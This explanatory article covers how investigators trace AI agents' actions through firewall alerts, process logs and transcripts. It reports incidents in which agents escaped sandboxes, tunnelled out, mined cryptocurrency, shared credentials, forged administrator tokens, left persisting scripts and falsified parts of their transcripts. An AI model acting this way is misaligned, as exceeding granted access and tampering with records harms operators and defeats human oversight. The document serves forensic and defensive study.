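# Reconstructing what an AI agent did from network and training records, and how far the records show intent

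## The records an AI agent leaves and the questions they must answer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as a command-line instruction. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. Developers train and test agents inside sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to contain the effects of those requests. The confinement sometimes fails. In an incident made public in December 2025, Alibaba's engineers traced a burst of firewall alerts to training runs of their model ROME. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After such an incident, someone has to work out what the agent did.

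The evidence comes from telemetry and transcripts. Telemetry is what the infrastructure records about its own operation, such as firewall alerts, traffic logs and lists of the programs that ran. A transcript is the stored record of one episode, which is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. It contains the prompt, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. (Engineers also call an episode a run, a rollout or a trajectory.) Reconstruction mostly means joining the two kinds of record. It belongs to digital forensics, a field with long experience of ordinary software but very little of agents. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in what they believe is the first forensic study of its kind. They see the central difficulty as establishing what the agent did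 and then comparing that with what its user requested, knew or intended.

### From a line of text to a packet

In an invented example, an agent in training has to repair a small weather program whose tests fail. At 03:12:07 the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here the command line) and gives it an argument (`python get_data.py`). The file `get_data.py` came with the program's code. At this point the model has only produced text.

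The software around the model recognises the tool call and forwards it to the sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the route on the platform that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses for training. The request enters through a server that is the only permitted path between the training machines and the sandboxes. It then passes through a component on the machine that hosts the sandbox and a proxy that serves that sandbox to a shell session, which runs the command and returns the output.

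The operating system then starts a process, a running copy of the Python interpreter, with a number, a parent process and a start time. The script looks up the name of a file server outside the company and tries to connect to it. Egress is traffic that leaves a protected environment, and operators usually restrict it to a list of permitted destinations. DSec does this separately for each sandbox, by network address, port and protocol. In the invented case, the list contains only a mirror of public software packages, so the firewall blocks the connection at 03:12:09 and raises an alert. The script stops trying to connect and prints "connection timed out". That line goes back to the model and into the transcript.

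Each layer recorded only part of what happened. The transcript has the command and the error message, but not the server's numerical address, which the script looked up and never printed. The process log has the interpreter and its parent, but nothing about failing tests. The alert has only an address and a port. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a semantic gap. Logs made by the agent's own software capture the reasoning and the choice of tool, but not the other programs a shell command may start. If `get_data.py` had started ten more programs, the transcript would still have one line. Monitoring at the operating system level would capture all ten, but not why they ran.

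Delay makes the gap wider. Suppose the script had instead registered a job for the system's scheduler to run an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with this structure. Application logs record the original request and the creation of the job, but not its later execution. System logs record the execution and the connection, and the better ones trace the files back to the agent's process, but they treat a whole session as one item and cannot identify which exchange with the model led to the job. AgentSight combines both kinds of record, but it follows only processes that descend from the agent and matches events that occur within 100 to 500 milliseconds of each other. It should therefore miss the delayed job, which the scheduler starts an hour later and which does not descend from the agent. Bao and colleagues instead label every file the agent writes,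 so that the job can still be linked to the agent when it runs. This worked in their two case studies, but they have not measured how often the labels are wrong. Their criticism of AgentSight on delayed jobs is based on its design, and they leave a side-by-side test to future work.

### Why there are so many transcripts

Reinforcement learning is training by scored attempts. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, divides it into three stages. In the rollout stage, the model acts in its environment, turn by turn, until the episode ends. In the reward stage, a program gives the resulting trajectory a single score. In the training stage, an algorithm uses the trajectories and their scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the adjusted model returns to the rollout stage. Each adjustment needs a whole batch of scored attempts, and one attempt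 by an agent can last several minutes, so developers run many at once to keep expensive processors busy. Evaluation works in nearly the same way, but developers use the scores only to measure the model.

A single job on DSec can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of the platform, about 160 machines, serves some 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, or about 35 new ones every second on average, and as many as 380,000 have been live at once. Half of the standard containers (the lighter kind of sandbox) last longer than 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts over three hours. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

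Developers keep the transcripts, or trajectories, because the training algorithm uses them to compute its adjustments to the model. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million. Earlier versions of DeepSeek's system also logged commands and their results so that an interrupted job could resume without running the same command twice. Because these records weren't designed for investigations, they may lack the container's identifier or a timestamp accurate enough to compare with a firewall's.

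### What each record holds

Six kinds of record appear in most investigations. DNS is the directory that translates internet host names into numerical addresses, and a proxy is a server that makes connections on behalf of other machines. A cloud identity log lists the requests that accounts and credentials make to a cloud provider's services. The entries below describe typical arrangements, but products differ and operators enable different features.

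| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | What it cannot show | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall alert | A firewall that the operator or cloud provider runs | Traffic that matched a rule: time, addresses, port, the rule itself | Traffic that matched no rule; the program behind the connection; often the sandbox, if many share one outward address | Not without control of the firewall or the alert store |
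| Traffic-flow log | Routers or the cloud provider's virtual network | Which addresses exchanged traffic, when, and how many bytes, including permitted traffic | The content; the program; the reason | Not without control of the network or the log store |
| DNS and proxy log | The name server; the proxy | The host name a machine looked up; at a proxy, often the account as well | Connections that bypass these servers; usually the content of encrypted traffic | Only by gaining access to those servers |
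| Process log | The host's operating system, or a monitor inside the sandbox | The program, its arguments, its parent process, often its container | Why the program ran; what a remote server did in response | Possibly, if the monitor sits inside the sandbox; much harder if it sits on the host |
| Cloud identity log | The cloud provider | Which credential called which service, when, and from what address | Who was using the credential: its owner, an agent or an intruder | Rarely the stored entries; a powerful credential might change the logging settings |
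| Transcript with chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) | The training or evaluation software, from the model's text and the tools' output | The prompt, reasoning, tool calls and results, in order | Effects that returned no text; computation that the model did not write out | In part: the agent supplies much of the content and can sometimes falsify the rest |

The records that are hardest for an agent to alter also contain the least information about it. A firewall alert is hard to forge but contains nothing about the agent's task, while the transcript includes the task, the plan and the command but is easier for the agent to alter. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence in multi-agent systems, therefore makes its first requirement that records be captured outside the agents' influence. Two cases support this requirement. Agents in DeepSeek's sandboxes searched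 the command service's logs for leftover answers and tried to forge user requests, and the company then restricted access to those logs even for processes with administrator rights. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

Even so, Gruber and Hilgert rate the transcript as the richest single source on an OpenClaw installation. Each tool call in it has an identifier, which the matching result repeats along with the output, an error flag and a time. OpenClaw's separate running log contains the same identifiers, so a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone or something has edited the transcript. The record of the model's reasoning is less complete, because OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider sends, and several providers send a summary instead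 of the full chain of thought. OpenClaw also does not store the exact text the model was given when it made a decision, and its memory files may have changed since.

Several proposals aim to prevent such gaps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it, with timestamps, session identifiers and the model version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for recording rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, and for protecting the records so that tampering is evident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, treats the context as most important, meaning all the text available to the model throughout the episode. It also acknowledges that nobody has studied in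 depth how to balance such logging against storage costs and data protection. Investigators should therefore expect less complete records than any of these proposals call for.

### Four questions

An investigator has to answer four questions from the records: what happened, which episode it came from, who initiated it, and for what purpose. People tend to ask all four at once, as "did the AI do it?", and then mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the rest. The weather program shows how distinct these questions are.

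The alert and the flow log show that at 03:12:09 a machine in the training cluster tried to reach an outside file server and the firewall blocked it. An investigator can be nearly certain of this without knowing whether an agent was involved, because many programs can run on the same machine. On one DeepSeek machine, the number of live containers peaked at 1,048 in a single day. Maintenance programs also run on such machines, and an intruder might be running code there too.

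To find the episode, the investigator checks the process log, where the entry for `get_data.py` at 03:12:08 includes a container identifier. The same identifier appears in the header of one transcript, which also contains the command. The identifier serves as a join key, a value that appears in two sets of records and lets the investigator match their entries. The match supports the finding that this episode produced this event, which is called action attribution. Here the finding is about as firm as such findings get. When several agents contribute to one result and any of them might have been enough to produce it, *HANSARD* calls for attribution in degrees rather than a yes or no.

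Attributing an action to an agent does not establish initiative, meaning how far the action came from the agent and how far from an instruction or other input that called for it. The task prompt may have told the agent to run the script, or a stranger may have planted the suggestion in a file that the agent read (prompt injection). The network records would be the same either way, and *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that injection and an agent's own harmful mistakes are hard to tell apart afterwards without a trace of how the agent decided. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four grades: directly instructed, derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction, autonomously initiated, and indeterminate. Suppose the prompt in the invented case says only "make the tests pass", and nothing the agent read recommends the script. The agent listed the files, opened `get_data.py`,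 which put the server's name in its context, and then ran the script, though nobody had told it to contact that server. Careful investigators could disagree about whether the agent acted autonomously or interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

Even if investigators conclude that the agent acted autonomously, they still have to establish its intent, which is the relation between the action and the outcome the agent chose it for. Suppose the file server holds one archive containing both the weather readings the program lacks and the answers the tests expect. An agent would run the same command whether it wanted to repair the program or copy the answers. DeepSeek encountered this problem in practice when its agents used package services to look for existing implementations of the code they had to write. Huang and colleagues conclude that checks on the final output cannot reliably establish whether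 an agent solved a task as intended.

The chain of thought may help distinguish the two agents. "I need the data file" would fit both, but a more explicit statement would be better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Rerunning the episode may not reproduce the behavior. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice, even with every setting under their control held fixed. The same request for a reminder could lead to a scheduled job or to an edit in a text file. A second run of the weather task might never touch `get_data.py`, and the investigator would still have to explain the run that did.

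## Matching firewall alerts to training episodes by time

Alibaba's engineers describe the ROME incident in two paragraphs of *Let It Flow*, in a section on safety training data. The first warning came from outside the training system, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning. The team held an urgent meeting. The alerts were severe and varied. Some recorded attempts to probe or reach resources on the company's internal network, and others recorded traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing very large amounts of calculation.

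At first the engineers treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either faulty egress controls or an intruder. But the violations recurred intermittently, with no clear pattern in time, "across multiple runs". (They do not explain whether a run is a training job or a single episode.) So they compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and with the RL traces, the transcripts from reinforcement learning. They report that the anomalous traffic "consistently coincided" with specific episodes in which the agent called tools and executed code. In the model logs for those episodes, they found the agent starting the tool calls and the code that led to the network activity.

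In the instance the engineers call most striking, the agent set up and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The inside machine opens such a tunnel, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it, and an outside computer can then reach back in through it. The kinds of alert the engineers list do not include the tunnel, and they may have found it only when they read the logs. The agent also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the engineers, the task prompts did not ask for either activity, and the tasks did not require them. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use, but comparing timestamps cannot test this claim about motive.

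Afterwards the team pooled the logs from the entire dataset and ran a statistical analysis to sort the unsafe behaviour into categories. It used the categories to build new training examples in which an agent meets a hidden hazard and avoids it. The paper gives the categories but not the statistics.

### What the engineers did not publish

The engineers describe the timestamp comparison in one sentence. They do not give the number of alerts, the number that matched an episode, or the period they examined. They include no log extracts and do not name the destinations of the tunnel or the mining traffic. They also do not state the matching rule, so a reader cannot tell how close in time an alert and a tool call had to be, or whether they had to come from the same machine.

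The most serious gap is the lack of a control comparison. The engineers do not report how often episodes were executing tools when the firewall raised no alerts. An agent that learns to write and repair software calls tools and executes code in nearly every episode, so finding tool calls in the matched episodes does little to set them apart from the others.

The model logs are better evidence. If a transcript contains a command that opens a connection to a particular outside address, and the firewall recorded a connection to that address a second later, the match is very unlikely to be chance. On this reading, the engineers used the timestamps mainly to choose which transcripts to open, which is a sensible way to search an archive of that size and doesn't require much precision. But without an extract from the logs, outsiders have to trust the engineers' judgement that the commands caused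 the traffic. That judgement is easier to trust for a tunnel, which needs an unusual command, than for the internal probing, since many ordinary commands look up or contact other machines on the network.

It is also unclear which model the logs belonged to. The engineers refer only to "the agent". Their account opens with the team "rolling out the instances for the trajectory", which is how the paper describes generating training data. The pipeline for that data ran several agent frameworks with different language models. Early in its training, ROME also learned from trajectories from stronger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* concluded from the position of the passage that these teacher models were responsible.

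The more natural reading seems to be that the model was ROME or an earlier version of it. The engineers matched the alerts to RL traces and twice describe the behaviour as occurring during reinforcement learning, and Alibaba was certainly not training Claude. The text does not settle which model it was, but the records probably could. Alibaba's training software discards any trajectory that began with too old a version of the model, so it has to track which version began each one. A list of version numbers for the matched episodes would identify the model and show whether the behaviour became more common as training went on, as one would expect if reinforcement learning produced it.

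The incident drew little attention until March 2026, when Axios reported it in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Neither the research team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' requests for comment. A day later, The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) named ROME itself as the agent, a firmer identification than the paper makes.

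One later statement may come from Alibaba. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion posted what they called a follow-up from the company, taken from an X account named FutureLab2025. In this version, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server departed from its task and simulated a mining program to create a suspicious process. Monitoring reportedly caught this immediately, and the incident reportedly took place in a strictly isolated sandbox and had no effect outside it.

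The statement is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the traffic reached the company's firewall, a tunnel ran to an outside address and the engineers at first suspected an intruder. It mentions neither the tunnel nor the probing, and could describe one of several episodes or a different incident. The commenter gave no evidence that it came from anyone who worked on the paper, so for now it is a lead to follow up rather than a correction. If it is genuine, it matters a good deal, because a mining program is much less surprising in a task about abnormal processor use.

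### How to match by time

The engineers did not publish their version of the method, but the general approach is simple. An investigator first aligns the clocks. Each record carries the time of the machine that wrote it, and two machines' clocks may differ by seconds, or by hours if one uses local time and the other universal time. A firewall may also stamp an alert when it finishes analysing a connection, rather than when the connection began. To measure the difference, the investigator looks for events that appear in both records, or creates one by making a harmless test connection from a sandbox at a known time and checking when the firewall logs it. Repeating the test on different days shows whether one of the clocks drifts.

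The next step is to set a tolerance, the largest time gap that still counts as a match. It has to cover the remaining clock error and the delay between a command and its traffic, which was two seconds in the weather program example. A command cannot cause traffic that came before it, so the window should extend further before the alert than after it. The investigator should fix the tolerance before seeing any matches, because a wide enough tolerance would make every alert match.

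Next, a tool call is a candidate match if it ran within the time tolerance of the alert and on the machine the traffic came from. The last step is to work out how many matches there would be if the alerts had nothing to do with the agent.

Suppose the firewall raises 12 alerts, and some episode is executing a tool at the time of each one. Suppose also that an episode spends 30% of its time executing tools and the rest waiting for the model to write. If only one episode runs at a time, an unrelated alert has a 0.3 chance of coming during a tool execution. If 12 unrelated alerts are independent of one another, the chance that all of them do so is 0.3^12, or about 5 in 10 million, so the match would be strong evidence of a connection.

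Training systems, however, run many episodes at once. With five in parallel, the chance that none is executing a tool is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. At least one is therefore executing a tool 83% of the time, and the probability that all 12 alerts match by chance is 0.83^12, or about 0.11. In general, if *n* episodes each execute tools for a share *p* of the time, the probability that *k* unrelated alerts all match is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*k*, which rises quickly as *n* grows.

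| Episodes in parallel | Share of time with at least one tool running | Chance that 12 unrelated alerts all match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | about 5 in 10 million |
| 5 | 83% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| 200 | practically 100% | nearly 1 |

Alibaba's sandbox manager can scale to tens of thousands of environments at once. The number running on the morning of the alerts is unknown. But if it was anywhere near that many, and the alerts were matched by time alone, traffic unrelated to the agent would also have "consistently coincided" with its tool calls.

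Matching alerts by source as well as time restores much of the lost information. If the 200 episodes are spread evenly over 40 machines and each alert identifies the machine, only five episodes are candidates for any one alert, and the probability of 12 matches by chance falls back to 0.11. With one episode per machine, it would again be 5 in 10 million. Because the ROME paper doesn't state its matching rule, the same sentence in it could describe overwhelming evidence or none.

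The value of a match also depends on how many episodes are running, which changes from minute to minute. In Alibaba's system, a wave of new episodes starts each time the software updates the model, and after a while only a few slow ones remain. An alert at the peak will almost always coincide with some episode's tool execution, so the match means little. When only two episodes are still running, no tool is executing 49% of the time, so a match is some evidence of a link. An investigator with few alerts might do best to start with those from the quiet periods.

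A wide time tolerance makes chance matches more likely, much as having many episodes does. Suppose the single episode in the example executes tools for 12 seconds in every 40. If the investigator accepts matches up to 6 seconds either side, each 12-second stretch becomes a 24-second window, and an unrelated alert falls inside one 60% of the time. The chance that all 12 alerts match rises from 5 in 10 million to about 2 in 1,000, roughly 4,000 times higher. At 14 seconds either side, the windows cover the whole timeline and every alert matches.

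### Why a burst counts as one event

All these figures assume that the alerts are independent, but they rarely are. A program that meets a blocked connection often tries again, so a single script can set off 12 alerts in ten seconds. If a tool is running at the first alert, it will probably still be running at the twelfth. The 12 alerts then amount to roughly one observation, and the chance of a complete match is closer to 0.3 than to 0.3^12. If they fall into three separate bursts, the chance is about 0.3^3, or 0.03, which is suggestive at best. The calculation should therefore use the number of separate occasions, but the engineers did not publish that number for the ROME alerts, which began with a burst and then recurred.

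A fairer test shifts the whole series of alerts in time and keeps the spacing between them. The investigator adds the same random amount, such as 5 hours and 17 minutes, to every alert time, wraps any alert pushed past the end of the record around to the beginning, and counts the matches again. This keeps the bursts intact and leaves the episodes in place, but it removes any real connection between the two series, so the remaining matches are coincidences. Repeating this 999 times, with a new random shift each time, shows how many matches coincidence alone can produce in these records. If 40 of the shifted series match at least as many alerts as the real one, the estimated probability of getting that many matches by coincidence is (40 + 1)/(999 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding one to each number counts the real series as one of the possible arrangements.

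The shift test has weaknesses. If training takes place only at night, most shifts will move the alerts into hours when no agent was running, and the real match will look stronger than it should. Shifting by whole days, or only within one training job, avoids this. A short record with one burst has few distinct positions, however many shifts are drawn. A strong match can still come from a common cause, such as a maintenance program that downloads updates whenever a batch of episodes starts. In the case with 200 episodes and no source matching, every shifted series matches all 12 alerts and the estimated probability is 1, which is correct because the timing carries no information there.

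METR made a rough comparison of this kind in the Hugging Face case. The agents in that evaluation had improvised a message board inside a shared software store. On the evening of July 9, one of them warned the rest to stop a risky experiment on their own tool-call systems, because the volunteers had all suddenly stopped posting. The investigators checked when agents had stopped running and found that seven had stopped in the five minutes before the warning. The next highest count for any five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours was four.

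Sixteen hours contain 192 such intervals end to end, so a cluster this large just before the warning would be an unusual coincidence. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment had ended those runs. They also note that many more agents stopped together in some later periods. A cluster of seven would have looked unremarkable in a comparison window of several days, which suggests that investigators should choose both the window and the tolerance before they count.

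### Rebuilding times that the records lack

Matching by time assumes that the transcripts record when each tool call ran. The transcripts METR received from OpenAI gave only approximate start and end times for each episode, and some episodes lasted days, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times of the actions in between.

The investigators used moments when an agent happened to see the current time. An agent might run a command that prints the date, for instance, or receive a web server's response containing the current time (often because the agent had internet access it was not supposed to have). A program searched the transcripts for these readings and checked that each one came from the right tool call and its result, since a transcript can also contain many unrelated dates. It rejected readings that contradicted the order of the transcript or the episode's start and end times.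 For the early parts of some transcripts, the investigators also used the creation time of the agent's first post on the message board.

For actions between two readings, the investigators estimated times by counting messages. Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at message 100 and 14:20 at message 140. Each of the 40 messages is given 30 seconds, so message 110 is placed at 14:05. This estimate can be wrong because messages take different amounts of time. If one early step was a ten-minute compilation, the other 39 took about 15 seconds each, and message 110 came at about 14:12. Before the first reading and after the last, the investigators extrapolated along a straight line only if at least four nearby readings fitted it well. Otherwise they used the approximate start or end time. They also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

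To test the method, they hid one known clock reading at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine estimates in ten were within about a minute, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. METR points out that this test overstates the method's accuracy. Clock readings tend to cluster, so a hidden reading usually has closer neighbours than an action in the middle of a long stretch without readings.

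The second check was smaller but more independent. OpenAI supplied the correct times of 20 actions, ten at clock readings and ten in between. The clock readings were accurate to within a few seconds, and the interpolated times to within a few minutes. Ten interpolated times are too few to rule out a fair number of larger errors. If one in four were off by more than a few minutes, a random sample of ten would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. The investigators conclude that errors are small in most of the relevant places but may reach hours in sparse regions and near the ends of transcripts.

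Times of this quality can show when hundreds of agents found the message board or how activity changed from hour to hour, and METR used them mostly for this. They would be a poor basis for matching one firewall alert to one tool call. For the single episode that runs tools for 12 seconds in every 40, a tolerance of 12 seconds either side would cover only about half of the timing errors. But 90% of the timeline would then count as a match, so 12 unrelated alerts would all match with probability 0.28. A tolerance of a minute would cover nine errors in ten, but every alert would match.

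Even the order of events can be uncertain. At least three agents seem to have learned to falsify a tool's output somewhat before the agent whose technique spread to the others. METR does not know why the earlier techniques didn't spread, and lists inaccurate timestamps as one possibility. Another apparent case of tampering was dated to before the message board existed. The investigators think this is a mistake: either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event wasn't tampering.

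The investigators used content to trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search every transcript for the point at which each was written. It found the exact tool call for 93. Three of the others came from agents whose transcripts had already ended, in one case about three and a half hours earlier. That agent had started a background process that posted a message whenever a certain archiving program ran, and the process kept posting long after the transcript ended. The investigators found the tool call that started the process, many hours before the message. Matching by time would have turned up only other agents that were active when the message appeared.

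## Tracing a network action to one episode among thousands

A firewall alert usually contains only addresses, a port and a time, with no message text to search for in the transcripts. To find the episode behind it, an investigator has to follow a chain of records. These link the connection to the process that opened it, the process to the container it ran in, the container to the tool call that started the process there, the tool call to its episode, and the episode to the model version that produced it. Each link needs a join key that appears in both records. If the key is missing, the investigator has to match the records by timing or similar content.

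| Link | Usual join key | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to process | Source address, port and time | Address translation; a proxy or cache that makes the connection itself |
| Process to container | Container identifier in the host's process log | A process that has left its container |
| Container to tool call | Text of the command, with the time | Background processes and scheduled jobs |
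| Tool call to episode | Tool-call identifier in the transcript | Missing or altered parts of the transcript |
| Episode to model version | Version number saved when the episode began | No saved version; an update partway through the episode |

### Addresses and process numbers

A sandbox usually has a private network address, which is valid only inside its own network. When the sandbox connects to the internet, a gateway performs address translation: it replaces the private address with a public one that many sandboxes share, and assigns a port number so that replies reach the right sandbox. Suppose the weather script's connection left its sandbox from 10.0.4.17, port 50112, and the gateway sent it on from the company's public address, port 31840. A firewall beyond the gateway records only the public address and port. If the gateway logged its translations, the investigator can recover the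 private address. Otherwise, any sandbox behind the gateway could have triggered the alert.

Private addresses are also reused. On DeepSeek's platform, a machine serves nearly 19,000 sandboxes on a typical day. If each machine had a pool of 1,000 private addresses, about 19 sandboxes would use each address in a day. Investigators therefore need the time of the action and a record of which sandbox had the address then. If the address was reassigned around that time, a clock error of a few seconds can lead them to the wrong sandbox.

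Process numbers have a similar weakness. Linux, the operating system in most sandboxes, can number processes separately inside each container. The Python process in the weather example might be number 41 inside its container and number 28113 on the host machine. An investigator who looks up 41 from the transcript in the host's log may find an unrelated program. Linux also reuses process numbers. A good process log therefore records both the container and host numbers, along with the process's start time and the container's identifier.

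If a process gets out of its container, the container's identifier no longer links it to an episode. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on July 9, and another did so independently that night. METR describes a test in which an agent's background process, running outside its container, executed a hidden command. If a virtual machine serves only one episode, the investigator can use the machine's identifier instead. If several episodes share the machine, the investigator needs a log that tracked the process from before it left the container.

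### When another program makes the connection

Many sandboxes get software from an internal package mirror, which downloads it from the internet for them. The outer firewall then records the mirror's address rather than the sandbox's. To trace the connection further, the investigator needs the mirror's log of which sandbox requested which package, and can match its entries to the outgoing connection by package name and time.

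Caching makes it harder to trace network activity to individual episodes. Suppose 200 episodes request the same package. The mirror downloads it once and gives the other 199 episodes the cached copy. The firewall log shows one connection, which the investigator can correctly attribute to the first request, but the other episodes produce no outside traffic. Whether an install command causes a connection depends on what the cache already contains, and the transcript may not show this. That is one reason to keep information about an agent's tools alongside its activity logs, as Ezell and colleagues recommend.

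OpenAI's sandboxes had this arrangement. The company designed them to get packages through internal mirrors, including an Artifactory repository. Agents found ways to make the repository fetch other things for them, and it became their main route to the public internet. Some requests then went through other relays, including a public screenshot service and a compromised sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Each relay opens a new connection from its own address, so an investigator can follow a request only if every relay kept a log or if some unusual text in the request survived the whole route.

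A cache can also carry the effects of one agent's action into another's episode. OpenAI found that an agent had caused the repository to store a software image it had chosen under the name of a trusted one. Another episode that requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute, and its transcript would have shown a routine request. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. If it had, an investigator could have correctly traced the resulting connections to the episode that ran the image, but the agent responsible for the substitution would have been in a different episode.

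### One credential for many agents

According to OpenAI's report, the company designed its research environment's controls to address risks including insufficient attribution of a model's network actions. Each run had its own container, but many runs used the same credential, by design, to log in to the package repository.

A shared credential is simple to manage, but it can't be used to match a logged action to a single episode. Suppose 2,000 episodes use one account and one of them uploads a file. The repository's log can show that a holder of the credential uploaded it, which leaves 2,000 candidates. The investigator can still narrow the search if the log also contains the sender's private address and the operator recorded which container had that address.

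The content of the upload may help identify the episode, though often less than an investigator would hope. In May 2026, agents in training began to leave notes for one another as files in the repository, which the shared credential let them do without an exploit. The first known note asked for a missing protein database file. An investigator could search for an episode whose task required that file, but a day later another agent in the same training experiment needed it too, so the note identified a task shared by more than one episode.

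On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders linked the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Knowing the evaluation is enough to stop all of it, though the staff on call advised that this wasn't necessary. Identifying the agent that ran the scan requires more information.

On June 26, one agent used the shared credential as a step towards getting an administrator's token, and another used the administrator's access to create a lasting account. Because the agents were sharing credentials on their message board, a later log entry under that account could have come from its creator or any agent that had read the board.

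OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but agents later reached parts of the rebuilt repository without logging in. Anonymous access is no easier to trace to an episode than access through a shared account.

OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache. They used it to make a new administrator token, which the repository accepted. Tracing the key would lead to the earlier episodes, while tracing the token's use would lead to later episodes involving a different model. An investigator who assumed that the agent that took the key also used it would get both the episode and the model wrong. Once agents have a signing key, a valid token also no longer proves that the repository issued it.

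Despite these difficulties, OpenAI attributes many individual actions in the Hugging Face intrusion to either an unreleased research model, which drove most of the intrusion, or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. For example, OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 Sol agent created a repository on Hugging Face, and that another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. It does not explain which records it used to make each match. Attributing an action to a model also requires a complete list of the models that were running. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped another, lightly used version.

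Giving each episode its own short-lived credential would restore much of the lost information. The software that starts the episode could create the credential and save its identifier with the transcript. If one agent gave its credential to another, the log would show it in use from the wrong container, which would be evidence of sharing. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its host machines, which should link processes to containers more reliably. Neither measure would help much once an agent could issue credentials or control the host.

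### Provenance graphs

A tool call can finish in a second and leave a process running for hours. When that process's parent exits, the operating system assigns the process a new parent. A list of running processes made later will therefore not show which command started it, but a log written when the process started will.

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident used this persistence deliberately, leaving scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. METR found that on July 11 one of these scripts posted the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A search for agents active at that moment would have missed the one responsible. METR counted 3,115 automated log entries on the board between July 7 and 13, and expects that it missed many.

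Security researchers use provenance graphs to trace delayed effects of this kind. The points in a provenance graph are processes, files and connections, and the arrows show which process created, read or changed what. In the weather example, one arrow runs from the shell to the Python process, another from `get_data.py` to the process that read it, and a third from the process to the outside address. An investigator starts at the connection and follows the arrows backwards, ignoring events that happened too late to have affected it. If the agent had downloaded the script an hour earlier, the arrows would lead back to that download.

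When a process runs for a long time, it is hard to tell which of its inputs led to a particular action. Suppose an agent keeps one Python session open throughout an episode. The session reads 50 files during its first 59 tool calls, and in the 60th it opens a connection using information from two of them. The log shows one process that read 50 files and then connected. Without more precise records, the connection appears in the graph to depend on all 50 files. Each file has its own history, so the number of apparent causes grows at every step back. Researchers call this dependency explosion. For this reason, Bao and colleagues objected to system logs that treat a whole agent session as one item.

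One remedy is to divide the process into shorter units and draw arrows only within them. For agents, a tool call is a natural unit because software can record when each one starts and ends. But the session might load a file in call 3 and use its contents in call 60. A graph divided at every call would omit that connection unless it also tracked the data in memory.

The same problem is harder with the model, because text it read at step 3 may remain in its context at step 60 and influence the command it writes. AgentSight can match that command to the processes it starts, and AgentLoupe can follow the files it writes, but neither shows which earlier sentence affected the model's choice. Drawing an arrow from everything in the context is technically defensible, but the resulting graph is nearly useless for identifying which text mattered.

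The message board made this problem worse across episodes. By the evening of July 9, a list of its top-level entries took up 14 megabytes. If listing the board counted as reading every message, a graph of who read whose messages would soon connect most agents to most earlier ones, so METR counted a read only when the agent did something non-trivial with the message. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each stretch of transcript that fitted into the model's context. They then matched writers with readers.

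The resulting database contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, although the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks much of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post. An attempt to post is therefore weak evidence that the post succeeded unless the investigator also finds the message on the board. The method's usefulness depends on how well GPT-5.6 Sol judged which messages mattered. Because the method started from the transcripts, it could not reveal that a transcript was missing.

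### How METR tested its coverage

The investigators' early collection contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators worked back from the board to the transcripts. METR drew 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of these to their writers. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. A failed search can therefore mean either that the record is absent or that the searcher missed it.

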